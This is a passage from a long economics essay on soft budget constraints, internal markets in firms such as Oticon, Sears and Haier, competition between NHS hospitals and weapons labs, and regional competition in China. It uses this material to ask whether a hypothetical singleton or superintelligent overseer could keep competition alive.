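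Guo and colleagues acknowledge that public agencies such as NASA and the US National Institutes of Health also paid for some of the early research behind capitalist inventions. But private companies and investors usually decided which of the resulting products to develop, and a single government did not have to fund them all.

### Partners who cannot trust each other

*Soft Budget Constraint and the Optimal Choices of Research and Development Projects Financing* (Huang and Xu, 1998) presents a theory of why firms with plenty of money might share research projects with outsiders. Guo and colleagues build on it with a model in which partners find it easier to stop a failing project because each knows something the other doesn't.

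One example is a new gene therapy for heart disease. A drug company knows how large the demand is, and an investor who specialises in gene therapy knows what the treatment will cost to make. The project runs into trouble, and rescuing it would cost 109. The partners could narrow the treatment to fewer diseases or combine it with older technology. When demand is high, narrowing the treatment brings the company 47 and the investor 65, a total of 112. Combining it with older technology brings the company 48 and the investor 40, a total of 88.

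The company does slightly better under the plan that is much worse overall, so it has a reason to understate demand, and the investor can't rely on what it says. A payment might solve this in a single case, but Guo and colleagues prove that when the partners' interests conflict in this way over a range of cases, no system of payments will both get honest reports and select the right plan. If the partners picked a plan at random, with a 70 per cent chance of getting it right, they would expect about 105 in return for their 109, so they prefer to stop. A single owner who employed both experts would know which plan was better and would go ahead.

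To test the theory, Guo and colleagues studied 271 firms and the new kinds of medicine that the US drug regulator approved between 1998 and 2018. For each year, they counted the research alliances that each firm had formed with outside partners five to ten years earlier. Firms that won an approval in 2018 had formed about 17 of these alliances on average, compared with about 5 for firms that did not. Across the whole sample, ten more alliances were associated with 0.16 more new medicines a year. The figure fell to 0.06 among publicly listed firms, for which the researchers could also account for size, profitability and research spending.

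These are correlations, and a company with more partners might simply have more projects and so more chances to succeed. The sample includes only firms that won at least one approval during the period, so it leaves out any firm that formed many alliances but never produced a new medicine. The data also don't show whether alliances stopped failing projects sooner, as the theory predicts.

The paper also reports that no company in Russia or China developed one of these medicines during the period. But Russia had abandoned socialism by then, and an American regulator's approvals are a poor measure of drug development by companies that sold mostly at home.

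Other research on medicines gives the theory only mixed support. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein's 2004 study of cancer drugs found that small firms with a single product were more likely than large ones to push it into the second stage of human trials, where it was less likely to do well. Managers seemed reluctant to give up their only drug. The pattern came mainly from small firms with a lot of cash, which supports the idea that available money makes people slow to stop. But it also shows that being independent is not enough to make a firm drop a weak project. A large company with ten drugs in development can drop one without losing the whole firm.

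### What would let an overseer refuse

One reply is that a singleton might have much better foresight. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the problem arises because the lender can't tell slow projects from fast ones. An overseer that could tell them apart would never fund the slow ones, so it would have none to rescue. A superintelligent machine might come close to this for a bridge or a factory, but in research even the inventor may not know at first how a project will turn out.

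Better information can also do harm if it arrives after the money is invested. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Antoine Faure-Grimaud in which a regulator oversees a large investment and can divert extra capital to it, at some cost. A poorly informed regulator leaves the project alone, because it will probably succeed if the manager works hard. But once a stock market opens, the firm's share price reveals in advance whether the project will fail. The regulator can then step in exactly when help is needed, so the manager stops trying. An overseer that watched every project closely but could not judge them at the start would have both problems.

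Another reply is that an overseer with many good projects to choose from will not waste money on bad ones. Maskin and Xu attribute this argument to Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland. If spending another 1 on a slow project would return 1.4, but spending it on a new project would return 1.6, even a single lender will stop the slow project. A benevolent lender will stop it too, as long as the new project's founder gains as much as the slow project's founder would. This could explain why soft budgets are less common in rich market economies, which have plenty of promising new firms.

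The argument depends on the overseer not having enough money for both the new project and the rescue. A singleton that could pay for both would not have to choose, so its wealth would make rescues easier unless it gave each funding body a fixed budget and never topped it up. Berglöf and Roland also show that the effect can work in reverse. Once a bank starts rescuing bad projects, it has less money for new ones and earns less from those it has already funded.

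An overseer could follow the logic of the drug alliances by dividing its money among many funds, each with its own experts and information. The funds would have to keep that information to themselves. Guo and colleagues argue that state-owned firms are in effect divisions of one firm, because the same government controls them all. If the overseer could order two funds to share their information, it would usually want to do so when a project was in trouble, because sharing would make a joint rescue worth its cost.

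Having two funders can also make a project harder to stop, as it did with Concorde. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build the supersonic airliner together, under a treaty with no cancellation clause. In 1964 a new British government wanted to withdraw, but its lawyers warned that France could sue for damages. The cost rose from an early estimate of about £150 million to more than £1 billion, and only fourteen of the aircraft entered airline service. The new lender in Dewatripont and Maskin's model helps because it is free to refuse funding, whereas Britain and France had each promised to provide it.

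Separate funds might also fail together. Janet Mitchell's work on banks, which Maskin and Xu summarise, suggests that a government may let one bank close but feel forced to rescue many at once, because too much knowledge about borrowers would be lost with them. Each bank then has a reason to keep lending to bad borrowers if it thinks others are doing the same. An overseer that was strict with projects might still end up rescuing the funds that paid for them. This would be less likely if the funds invested in different things and reported their losses promptly.

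The overseer could instead decide by lottery, which resembles Xavier Freixas's proposal that central banks rescue failing banks at random. A founder who gains 0.4 from finishing and loses 0.1 from being stopped will still apply unless the chance of refusal is above 80 per cent. Officials would not have to choose whom to refuse, but to deter such founders they would have to let the lottery stop more than four in five slow projects, even though each would look worth finishing.

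### What impatient lenders miss

Divided lenders stop good projects as well as bad ones. Dewatripont and Maskin add a third kind of project to their model that takes two periods but is very profitable. After one period, lenders can't tell it from a weak project that is running late. Capable founders can choose between this project and a fast one, and they will choose the fast one if they expect lenders to stop anything unfinished.

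Suppose 90 of 100 founders are capable. A fast project costs 1 and returns 1.3, while a long one costs 2 and returns 3. With small lenders, the 90 capable founders choose fast projects, the weak founders stay away, and the total gain is 27. A large lender that finishes every project would gain 90 from the capable founders' long projects. It would lose 1.1 on each of the ten weak founders, because close supervision isn't worthwhile when so few projects need it. Its net gain would be 79, almost three times the gain with small lenders.

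The best argument for a patient central funder in Dewatripont and Maskin's model is that putting up with some bad projects can be worth it when good ones take a long time and look much like bad ones at first. They thought this might help explain why German and Japanese companies, which relied more on long relationships with banks, seemed less preoccupied with quick profits than British and American ones.

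This patience later proved expensive in Japan, where many banks in the 1990s kept lending to companies that could not repay them. Maskin and Xu cite an estimate that bank rescues there cost 30 per cent of a year's national income. A large lender has the advantage only if enough founders are capable. If only 40 of the 100 were capable, the large lender would gain 40 on their long projects but lose more than 40 on the other 60 founders, while small lenders would still gain 12.

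An overseer could set up small funds that never gave a second loan and a large one that did. Every weak founder in the economy would apply to the large fund. With ten of them losing 1.1 each, it would need at least eleven capable founders with long projects to cover its losses. It could attract those capable founders if long projects paid well enough, but the overseer would have to accept the weak projects there and resist the temptation to let the small funds give second loans too.

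## Markets run inside firms and governments

An overseer that divided its money among separate funds would then have to leave them alone, even when it thought they were making a mistake. Economists have studied the same difficulty for decades in large companies, between the head office and its divisions.

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, asks why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. Suppose a carmaker buys the company that supplies its seats. It could tell the seat company's managers to carry on as before, and step in only when it expected a net gain. The combined firm would never do worse than the two separate ones, and would sometimes do better. The same argument would justify the next merger and the one after that, until a single firm ran the whole economy. Defenders of a singleton argue in much the same way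 that it could keep today's competition and intervene only against destructive races.

Oliver Williamson thought such selective intervention fails because it depends on promises nobody can enforce. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he lists four. The carmaker promises to let the seat division keep its profit, to step in only when it expects a net gain, and to report and share those gains honestly. The division's manager promises to take good care of machines that now belong to the carmaker.

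Head office and the division's manager can both cheat. Suppose the division sells its seats for 100 and spends 70 on making them. If head office cuts the internal price to 90 and adds a charge of 10 for overheads, the division's profit falls from 30 to 10, although the manager has done nothing wrong. The manager can skip maintenance, which adds 5 to this year's profit, and the carmaker may learn only years later that its machines have lost 20 in value. Firms usually respond by paying managers a salary and supervising them, which removes the reason to cheat but also much of the reason to work hard.

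Rewards for invention suffer in a similar way. An independent supplier that finds a cheaper way to make seats can refuse to share the profit with its customer. If the supplier is instead a division of the customer's firm, other divisions will say they helped, and head office will find it awkward to let the division's staff earn far more than everyone else. If the idea fails, the division will ask for help with its losses. Williamson thinks firms forgive failure more readily than markets do, partly because colleagues expect a fair hearing. A soft budget constraint is an extreme form of this forgiveness.

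### Is restraint impossible?

Williamson called selective intervention impossible. Nicolai Foss, who studies how firms organise themselves, replied in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?* (2006) that most of Williamson's argument is about the cost of merging. For example, a manager might neglect the machines even if head office never intervened. Foss adds that the argument assumes courts enforce promises between independent firms fairly well. Where courts are weak, people may keep their promises more reliably inside a firm than in a market.

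This second objection could help a singleton that replaced corrupt courts with honest ones. But Williamson describes a firm as its own final court of appeal in disputes between its divisions. A singleton would have that role in everyone's disputes, including those between formally independent companies.

In an earlier paper, *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (2001), Foss points out that bosses delegate decisions all the time, so it can't be strictly impossible for them to refrain from overruling their staff. They may hold back to protect their reputation. Suppose staff work harder when they trust head office to approve whatever they propose, and the extra effort is worth 2 a year to the firm. Then they propose a project that would lose 5. Blocking it saves 5 but permanently destroys their trust. If head office discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, that trust is worth 20,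 so it does better to approve the project. At 50 per cent, the trust is worth only 4, so head office blocks the project.

A singleton that expects a long future might refuse rescues, and it might avoid interfering with its staff for the same reason. But it would have that reason not to interfere only if it needed the staff's effort. A superintelligent machine that could do the work itself would lose little if people stopped trying.

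Outsiders, too, may doubt a promise of restraint. Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, gives the example of Blue Moon, a beer that appeals to people who like small breweries. Its marketing staff worked hard to hide that the giant Molson Coors made it. Klein infers that drinkers don't believe a big parent company will leave a small brand alone, though some may prefer to give their money to a small brewer.

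Recent research suggests that frequent intervention can sometimes help. *Functional Strategy Implementation in Multi-Unit Organizations* (2025), which Foss wrote with Phillip Nell, Torben Pedersen and Michael Glock, studied a large European financial company. The sample, described in Foss's *More on Selective Intervention*, covered 528 local units in 13 countries, belonging to 48 functions such as IT and personnel. Units that reported that headquarters often overruled decisions across their function also carried out headquarters' strategies more fully. Foss and his colleagues think that frequent, visible intervention shows staff what headquarters wants, while rare intervention leaves them unsure. Frequent intervention may therefore help an overseer that wants people to follow its plan, but the study did not measure whether anyone found a better one.

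### Good intentions and better information

Even if a singleton, unlike a carmaker, had no wish to take anyone's profits, that would not be enough, for reasons the Toulouse economist Jacques Crémer explains in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle* (2010). In older theories of contracts, an owner offers terms to a worker and then plays no further part. Crémer finds that in every formal solution to Williamson's puzzle, the owner can still act after both sides have agreed the terms. The worker then has to guess what the owner will do next, and the owner can't credibly promise to do nothing.

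Crémer reviews one model in which an owner can manipulate the measure of a division's performance, and another in which the owner can audit the division but can't commit to doing so often enough. In his own model, information can do harm even when nobody behaves badly. Suppose an able manager values keeping her job at 10 and avoiding effort at 2, and effort raises the chance of a good result from 50 to 80 per cent. If the owner sees only results, a bad one is taken as a sign of low ability and she is dismissed. Effort then raises her chance of keeping the job by 30 percentage points, which is worth 3 to her, so she makes the effort. If the owner can see her ability directly, she keeps the job even after a bad result and has no reason to try.

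The owner acts fairly and sensibly in keeping an able manager once the result is in, but it would have done better to know less. Foss likewise suggests that managers can commit themselves to restraint by staying ignorant of a project's details, which is easier when several layers of staff separate them from it. A singleton with excellent surveillance would find it hard to stay ignorant or to convince people that it had.

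### Playing at markets

Economists argued about a similar scheme for whole countries before the Second World War. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If it owned every mine and factory, nobody would buy or sell steel and machinery, so there would be no prices to show what these were worth in other uses. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that the state could simulate the missing market. People would choose their own jobs and purchases, while a planning board set the prices of materials and machines. Managers would take those prices as given, use the cheapest method, and expand production until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. Abba Lerner did much of the work of refining this last rule.

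The board would find the right prices by trial and error. Suppose it sets the price of steel at 10, and steelworks offer 50 tonnes while their customers ask for 90. It tries 20, and the steelworks offer 100 while customers want only 60. At 15, the steelworks offer 75 and customers want 75, so the board has found the right price without having to learn how to make steel.

Mises dismissed this as "playing market". As Foss summarises the objection, managers would not plan their investments for the long term if the board could overrule them at any time. They also would not own their factories, so they would not keep the full gain from a good decision or bear the full loss from a bad one. Friedrich Hayek objected instead to Lange's rule that managers use the cheapest method, because in his view nobody knows which method is cheapest until rivals try to undercut one another. Much of what people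 know about their own machines and customers is also short-lived or hard to put into words, so they can't easily report it to a board.

A far more capable planner would escape some of these objections. Shortly before his death in 1965, Lange wrote that an electronic computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. This was optimistic about the computers of the time, but a superintelligent machine could probably do the calculations. Surveillance could also give it much of what managers already know. It might be especially good at deliberately coordinating many changes at once, as when a new engine needs a new gearbox and a new factory. The management writer Chester Barnard emphasised this kind of coordination, and Williamson thinks that economies need it as well as the separate adjustments people make in response to prices, which Hayek admired.

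Mises's objection about managers would still apply as long as the managers were people with their own interests, and Crémer's model suggests that better information could make the problem worse. A planner might avoid the problem by replacing them with machines that shared its goals, but it would then lose the independent judgement it hoped to gain from competition. Hayek's argument about discovery is even harder to answer, because the planner would still need to try new processes and decide which trials to fund.

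### Who gets the money inside a company

Large companies make such decisions whenever their divisions compete for funds. *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) explains why a head office might do this well. Suppose two divisions each have 10 to invest. Every 10 invested in the first returns 15, and every 10 invested in the second returns 11. As separate firms that couldn't borrow, they would get back 26 in total. A head office can move all the money to the first division and get back 30 without raising outside money. Stein calls this "winner-picking". His model implies that it may work better when head office oversees a few closely related projects, but a singleton would oversee everything.

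Head offices don't always fund their best divisions. *The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) models a company whose divisions struggle for power. If the divisions have similar resources and prospects, money goes to the better one. If they differ greatly, money can go to the worst, because head office may have to support a weak division to stop it from fighting over what the strong one earns. American data from 1979 to 1993 fit this model. Diversified companies misallocated investment, more so when their divisions' opportunities differed, and stock markets valued those companies less. According to NBER's summary of the research, *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment*, diversified companies were worth 9.6 per cent less on average than comparable firms in a single business.

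The discount does not prove that diversifying destroyed value. José Campa and Simi Kedia showed in 2002 that much of it reflects which companies chose to diversify, since many were already doing badly. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* also notes that economic theory gives no obvious reason to expect head offices to waste money systematically, even when managers pursue their own interests.

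*Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* explains how moving money between divisions can hurt a firm even when head office makes no mistakes. Suppose a manager can raise her division's earnings by 2 through effort that reduces her satisfaction by 0.8, and she gets 0.5 of satisfaction from each unit of money she controls. If she keeps the extra 2, she gains 1 and makes the effort. If head office will move half of it to a better division, she gains only 0.5 and doesn't make the effort. Moving that money might have earned the firm an extra 0.3, but the firm loses the 2 she would have earned. A head office that always chose the best division would have this problem as much as one that chose badly, because managers would know that it was going to move the money.

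Competition for funds can also encourage people to hide what they know. *Resource Allocation Decisions under Imperfect Evaluation and Organizational Dynamics* (Schlapp, Oraiopoulos and Mak, 2014) compares two drug companies. GlaxoSmithKline, formed by a merger in 2000, set up six research centres that were supposed to behave like small biotechnology firms. Staff earned large rewards for advancing their own centre's drugs, but a central board decided which drugs received money for the larger trials. Wyeth also had a central board, but it tied its scientists' bonuses to the results of the whole company. This gave them a reason to share bad news about their projects, though it did little to reward an outstanding team.

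In a model by Schlapp and colleagues, each manager can put effort into investigating a project and then choose whether to recommend it honestly. If tests are precise, the company should reward managers mainly for their own projects. For novel products, which are harder to evaluate, it should reward them entirely for the company's overall performance. This is awkward for an overseer that wants rival teams to explore the unknown, because individual rewards work worst for the projects that are hardest to evaluate.

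### Oticon, Sears and Haier

The Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon went much further in copying a market. Its share of the world market fell from 15 per cent in 1979 to 7 per cent in 1987, and its board hired Lars Kolind as chief executive. In 1991 he abolished departments and most job titles and introduced what he called the "spaghetti organisation". Anyone could propose a project, employees chose which ones to join, and project leaders recruited staff and negotiated their pay. A committee of Kolind and three other managers had to approve each project. Foss reports that projects had to relate to Oticon's business and make a positive return within three years at a discount rate of 30 per cent. A project that cost 100 and paid out only at the end of the three years would have to return about 220.

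Under the new system, staff soon revived a design for an in-ear hearing aid that the old management had neglected since 1979. Product development time halved, and by 1993 Oticon had launched 15 new products, after launching none in the last years of the old system. Between 1991 and 1995 its revenue almost doubled, from 477 million to 940 million kroner, and its profit margin rose from 1.8 to 12.4 per cent.

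But project leaders poached one another's staff, and some teams kept knowledge to themselves. About 70 projects ran at a time, and the committee kept records of only the biggest 10 to 20. It often stopped or changed projects it had already approved. Employees complained about this at a company meeting in 1995, and from 1996 Oticon restored some of its hierarchy. Managers began to propose more of the projects themselves, examined them more carefully in advance, and rarely stopped one once it had started. Qian and Xu's funders, who can't stop bad projects, also rely on screening them in advance.

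Foss concludes that the committee's interventions were the main reason the experiment failed, because Kolind had promised freedom without committing himself to leave projects alone. IMD's *Untangling spaghetti* (2014), a business-school case, instead credits the bottom-up system with almost two decades of growth, after which the company had become too big for it and an expensive new product failed. Oticon's finances don't show which account is right. Revenue rose by another 73 per cent between 1996 and 1999, after the retreat had begun, and margins improved. But Foss notes that most innovations in those years built on the fully digital hearing aid that Oticon launched in 1996. He suggests that a firm might do best to alternate between loose and tight organisation.

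At the American retailer Sears, the internal market did more obvious damage. In 2008 Eddie Lampert, the hedge-fund manager who was Sears's chairman and largest shareholder, divided the company into more than 30 units, each with its own president, board and profit figures. He argued that decentralised systems produce better information. In 2013 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that the units were fighting over space in the company's advertising leaflets. The appliance unit had to pay fees to the unit that owned Kenmore, Sears's own brand, which meant it could earn more by promoting a competitor's machines. Some units cut sales staff because they expected other units' staff to serve their customers.

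The fight over leaflets was a destructive race inside one company, since one unit could gain space only if another lost it. Sears's revenue fell from $53 billion in 2006 to $40 billion in 2012, and it went bankrupt in 2018. Sales were already falling before the reorganisation, Lampert spent little on the shops, and online retailers would have hurt Sears anyway. Still, the units shared shops, customers and a reputation, so much of what each did to improve its own figures cost the others money. Unit heads also still had to ask Lampert for funds.

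Haier, a Chinese maker of refrigerators and washing machines, has had more success. Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini described its system in *Harvard Business Review* in 2018. Haier had split itself into more than 4,000 "microenterprises", most with 10 to 15 employees. A few hundred sold to the public or developed new businesses, and the rest sold these units parts and services such as design or manufacturing. A unit that disliked an internal supplier's offer could buy from another company. If a unit missed its basic targets for three months in a row, its leader could lose the job to a challenger. Over the previous decade, gross profit in the main appliance business had grown by 23 per cent a year.

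The right to buy elsewhere is a plausible reason for Haier's success, although China's appliance market also grew quickly in those years and nobody can compare Haier with an identical company that kept the old structure. An internal supplier at Haier has to match prices set by firms that Haier doesn't control, and head office can't protect it just by changing a number in the accounts. An overseer could give its agencies the same right if some suppliers really were independent of it.

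### What hospitals compete on

England has tried competition between public hospitals twice, with opposite effects on death rates. In 1991 the government created an "internal market" in the National Health Service. Hospitals became separate trusts and competed for contracts from local health authorities and some family doctors, at prices the two sides negotiated. Carol Propper and colleagues reported in 2008 that while the government encouraged competition, death rates after heart attacks became worse in areas with more rival hospitals than in areas with fewer. Waiting times fell in the competitive areas.

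The buyers could see prices and waiting times, but the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999. Suppose a hospital charges £5,000 for a treatment that costs it £4,000. If it saves £200 per treatment by employing fewer nurses, it can cut its price to £4,800, keep the same margin and win a contract from a hospital that kept its nurses. Hospitals therefore had a strong reason to save money in ways buyers couldn't see, even though nobody had chosen to trade lives for shorter waits.

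The second attempt began in the 2000s. The government fixed a national price for each type of treatment, and from January 2006 it let patients choose between several hospitals for planned care. A hospital could no longer attract patients by charging less. In the same example, spending an extra £200 per patient on nurses would cut the margin on each from £1,000 to £800, so a hospital with 1,000 patients would gain if better care attracted more than 250 extra patients.

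Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper compared about 160 hospitals before and after the reform. Death rates fell more where patients had more hospitals within reach, and hospitals there did not spend more. Zack Cooper and colleagues separately found that death rates after heart attacks fell about 0.3 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation of extra competition.

Critics replied that heart attack patients don't choose their hospital, because an ambulance takes them to one. The economists had used heart attacks partly for that reason, since hospitals can't easily improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients. They think competing for planned operations leads a hospital to improve its management, which also helps emergency patients.

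Nicholas Bloom, Propper and colleagues tested this explanation using the fact that governments rarely close hospitals in constituencies they fear losing at the next election. These places therefore have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to hospital quality. The researchers found that an additional rival hospital improved management and raised heart-attack survival rates by almost 10 per cent.

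These results are encouraging for bounded competition. Every hospital belonged to the same public service and the government set the prices, yet competition still saved lives. Patients and their doctors decided where the money went, so a hospital could lose income without an official having to judge it. But politicians decided which hospitals stayed open. The difference between the two reforms also shows how much depends on the overseer's rules. In the 1990s the government's rules rewarded the wrong thing, and researchers took years to measure the harm. They could measure it only because competition varied from place to place and hospitals recorded patient deaths.

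### Rival laboratories and design bureaus

Governments have also set up rival teams to develop weapons, which have no ordinary customers. The United States designed its first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico. After the war, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence campaigned for a second laboratory. Scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, opposed it. But Teller had supporters in Congress and in the Air Force, which considered setting up its own laboratory. The Commission opened the second laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952.

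Livermore's first three nuclear tests failed, and one left much of its test tower standing. A strict funder might have closed the laboratory then. In 1956, however, Teller promised the Navy a warhead small enough for a submarine-launched missile, which was more than the Los Alamos scientists were willing to promise. Livermore's design entered service on the Polaris missile in 1960. This ambition also had a drawback, as engineers later discovered a faulty safety device that would probably have stopped many of those warheads from exploding.

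The University of California managed both Los Alamos and Livermore for more than fifty years, and the same government funded them and chose between their designs throughout. Yet each laboratory had its own director and staff, who were willing to say that the other laboratory was wrong. Until 1992, nuclear tests also gave results that neither side could dispute. After testing stopped, the competition depended more on expert opinion. In 2007, officials chose a Livermore design for a new warhead over one from Los Alamos without a nuclear test of either, but Congress refused to fund it.

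The Soviet Union, which allowed very little competition in its civilian economy, made its aircraft designers compete. They worked in separate bureaus under chiefs such as Artem Mikoyan, Semyon Lavochkin, Alexander Yakovlev and Pavel Sukhoi. The state gave several bureaus similar requirements, paid them to build prototypes, and had military pilots test the aircraft. In the late 1940s it asked for a jet fighter with swept-back wings. Mikoyan's bureau produced the MiG-15, which Soviet factories built in the thousands. The factories built only 235 of Lavochkin's fighter, and Yakovlev's never went into production.

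A bureau that lost could be shut down. The state closed Sukhoi's in 1949, after one of its jets crashed, and let it reopen only after Stalin's death in 1953. The closure may have been a mistake, since the bureau later designed some of the country's best fighters, but it showed that designers couldn't count on a rescue. The judging wasn't always fair either. Yakovlev held a senior post in the aviation ministry from 1940 to 1946 while running his own bureau. Stalin and his officials made the final choices, and a designer who fell out with them had no other customer.

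The officials had a strong reason to choose well, because the aircraft might soon have to fight. The MiG-15 fought American jets over Korea from 1950, and Soviet leaders learned more from its performance there than they could have from any ministry report. Kornai accepted that socialist countries could develop new military products, and this pressure from abroad may partly explain why. A singleton could copy the separate bureaus, prototypes and test flights, but with no foreign rivals it would need another way to learn that its judges had picked the wrong aircraft.

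## Regions competing under one sovereign

A ruler has less control over a regional government than over a design bureau or a company division, because a region has its own taxes, land and residents. Regions compete to attract people and capital that could go elsewhere. Their leaders may also compete for promotion by the central government.

The economist Charles Tiebout described how towns compete for residents in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Economists had thought that no market could reveal how much people wanted a public service such as a park, because each resident would understate its value to avoid paying for it. Tiebout answered that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. If one town charges 10 in tax for basic schools and another charges 30 for excellent ones, families who value the better schools at more than the extra 20 will move to the second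 town.

The theory assumes that people know what every town offers, can move without cost, and don't have to live near a job. No real place is like this, but house prices suggest that families do compare towns. In 1969 Wallace Oates studied 53 towns in New Jersey and found that homes were worth more where schools spent more, and less where taxes were higher. As in Archipelago, a higher authority has to stop the towns from closing their borders.

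Yardstick competition can work even if nobody moves between regions. A governor whose region grew by 4 per cent probably did well if similar regions grew by 2 per cent, and badly if they grew by 6. The comparison allows for shared luck, such as a fall in the price of oil. Both rulers and voters can make it. Timothy Besley and Anne Case reported in 1995 that American governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose office, but less so if neighbouring states had also raised taxes.

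### A useful distortion

The political scientist Barry Weingast asked what stops a government from plundering markets if it is strong enough to protect them. His answer, in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995), was "market-preserving federalism", which has five conditions. Each level of government has its own defined powers. The regions have the main authority over their economies. The centre keeps a common market, so that goods, people and capital can cross regional borders. Regions face hard budget constraints and can't borrow without limit. The centre can't take back the regions' powers at will.

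A singleton could create the first four conditions by decree, but it would have trouble making anyone believe in the fifth. China, one of Weingast's examples, shows the problem. In 1994 Beijing rewrote the tax system, and the central government's share of revenue rose from 22 to 56 per cent in a year. The provinces bargained over the terms but had no independent court to appeal to.

Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland explained in 1998 how competition between regions can harden budgets. In their model, which Maskin and Xu summarise, the manager of a state factory will accept a painful reorganisation only if the alternative is bankruptcy. The government must choose between rescuing the factory and spending the money on infrastructure.

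Suppose rescuing a failing factory costs 10 and saves jobs worth 12, while a road costs the same and raises output by 11. A central government would rescue the factory. A regional government might expect the road to attract a private company worth another 5 to the region, so it would value the road at 16 and refuse the rescue. If every region does the same, the companies stay where they were and each road brings only 11. But factory managers now know that no rescue is coming, so they reorganise, and each region may end up with both a road and a working factory.

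The refusal is believable because each region counts a company taken from its neighbour as a gain. The same error would lead a region to pay 10 for a road that raised output by only 8. So this rivalry is partly a destructive race, and the wasteful part hardens the budgets. An overseer that stopped regions from luring companies away from one another would save the money spent on bad roads, but it would make rescues more attractive again.

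Maskin and Xu also mention a simpler reason for harder budgets in China. Beijing had handed much of its fiscal authority to local governments even before the reforms of the late 1970s, and those governments often couldn't afford to rescue a firm. This limits bailouts only if local governments can't borrow freely, so Qian and Roland wanted the centre to keep control of money and credit while the regions controlled spending.

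### Growth and promotion in China

Chenggang Xu calls China's system "regionally decentralised authoritarianism" in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (2011). The Communist Party's leaders in Beijing decide who runs each province, while regional governments run most of the economy. The Soviet Union had organised its economy mainly by industry, with one ministry for steel and another for tractors, which made it hard to judge which minister had done better. Each Chinese province had its own farms, steelworks and machine shops, so Beijing could compare them, and a reform could fail in one place without stopping production everywhere.

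In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou tested whether Beijing rewarded growth, using data on 254 party secretaries and governors in 28 provinces from 1979 to 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. A one-standard-deviation increase in average growth raised the chance of promotion by about a third. Growth over a leader's whole time in office mattered more than growth in the latest year, which is sensible because a single year's growth may be due to luck.

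Other researchers could not confirm this. In 2012 Fubing Su, Ran Tao and two co-authors re-examined the careers of provincial leaders and found no reliable link between growth and promotion. They thought local officials chased factories mainly because they needed the tax revenue. Victor Shih and colleagues studied the Party's Central Committee that same year and also found no reward for growth, though connections to top leaders helped officials advance. Later work partly reconciles these results. Ruixue Jia and colleagues found in 2015 that growth helped provincial leaders who had such connections, and Pierre Landry and colleagues found in 2018 that performance mattered more for the promotion of county officials than provincial ones.

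If Su and his co-authors are right about revenue, that is encouraging for a singleton. Competition for taxpayers depends mostly on letting regions keep the taxes they raise, and investors judge the results, whereas a promotion contest depends on a central judge who measures the right thing and resists favouritism.

Rivaton and Southwood, in *China's growth machines*, make the case for this rivalry. They compare Beijing to the rule-maker of a tournament among cities, and note that governments below the national level do about 85 per cent of public spending. In 2008 the city of Hefei put $500 million into a production line for the screen maker BOE, then the ninth-largest producer of its kind and now the largest. The province of Zhejiang quietly supported the carmaker Geely when only companies chosen by the state were supposed to make cars. The founders of the phone maker Vivo's parent company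 left Zhongshan for neighbouring Dongguan because Zhongshan would not give them shares.

Geely is the most useful of these examples because it survived even though the central rules would have kept it out. But successes are easier to remember than failures such as HSMC, a chip factory backed by a district of Wuhan. The project was supposed to cost 128 billion yuan, and it collapsed in 2020 without making a chip.

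### False figures and closed borders

When promotion depends on reported results, officials have a reason to invent them. The worst case came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of rapid industrialisation, which began in 1958. Local leaders competed to announce record harvests, and Beijing claimed a national grain crop of 375 million tonnes, which officials later revised to about 200 million. The state took grain from villages as though the reports were true, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. James Kung and Shuo Chen found in 2011 that provinces took more grain if their leaders were one step short of full membership of the Central Committee, and so had most to gain from impressing Beijing.

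Local officials have continued to falsify figures, though nothing as deadly has happened since. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that local governments there had falsified their revenue figures from 2011 to 2014. A year later Inner Mongolia said that about 40 per cent of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. The political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared provinces' reported growth with their electricity use, which is harder to fake. The gap widened in years when provincial leaders changed, which was when good figures were most valuable.

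Regions can also win by shutting out one another's goods. In the late 1990s Shanghai charged much higher fees to register cars made in Hubei than cars made in Shanghai, and Hubei retaliated with a charge on Shanghai's cars. In *Local Protectionism, Market Structure, and Social Welfare* (2021), Panle Jia Barwick, Shengmao Cao and Shanjun Li found that state-owned carmakers and joint ventures sold far better in their home provinces than elsewhere, mainly because of subsidies and other local favours. They estimated that this distortion cost buyers 21.9 billion yuan, equal to 41 per cent of the money spent on the subsidies.

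Weingast's third condition gives the centre the job of stopping regions from closing their borders to each other's goods. This is one of the most clearly useful things an overseer can do, since a closed border usually does harm whatever the region's motive. Yet even China's central government, which could dismiss any of the officials responsible, has spent decades removing such barriers and hasn't finished.

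### Learning from 633 experiments

China's leaders often try a policy in a few places before deciding whether to adopt it everywhere. This is close to what defenders of a singleton hope for. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020, led by 98 central ministries and commissions. About 46 per cent never became national policy, so the trials were more than a formality.

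The choice of sites made the results hard to interpret. China's main planning agency says test sites should be fairly representative, but in 80.7 per cent of the experiments they were richer on average than the places left out. In about half of all the experiments, the difference was too large to be explained by chance. Wang and Yang checked whether there might be a good reason for this, such as complicated policies needing skilled administrators, but simpler experiments were no more representative.

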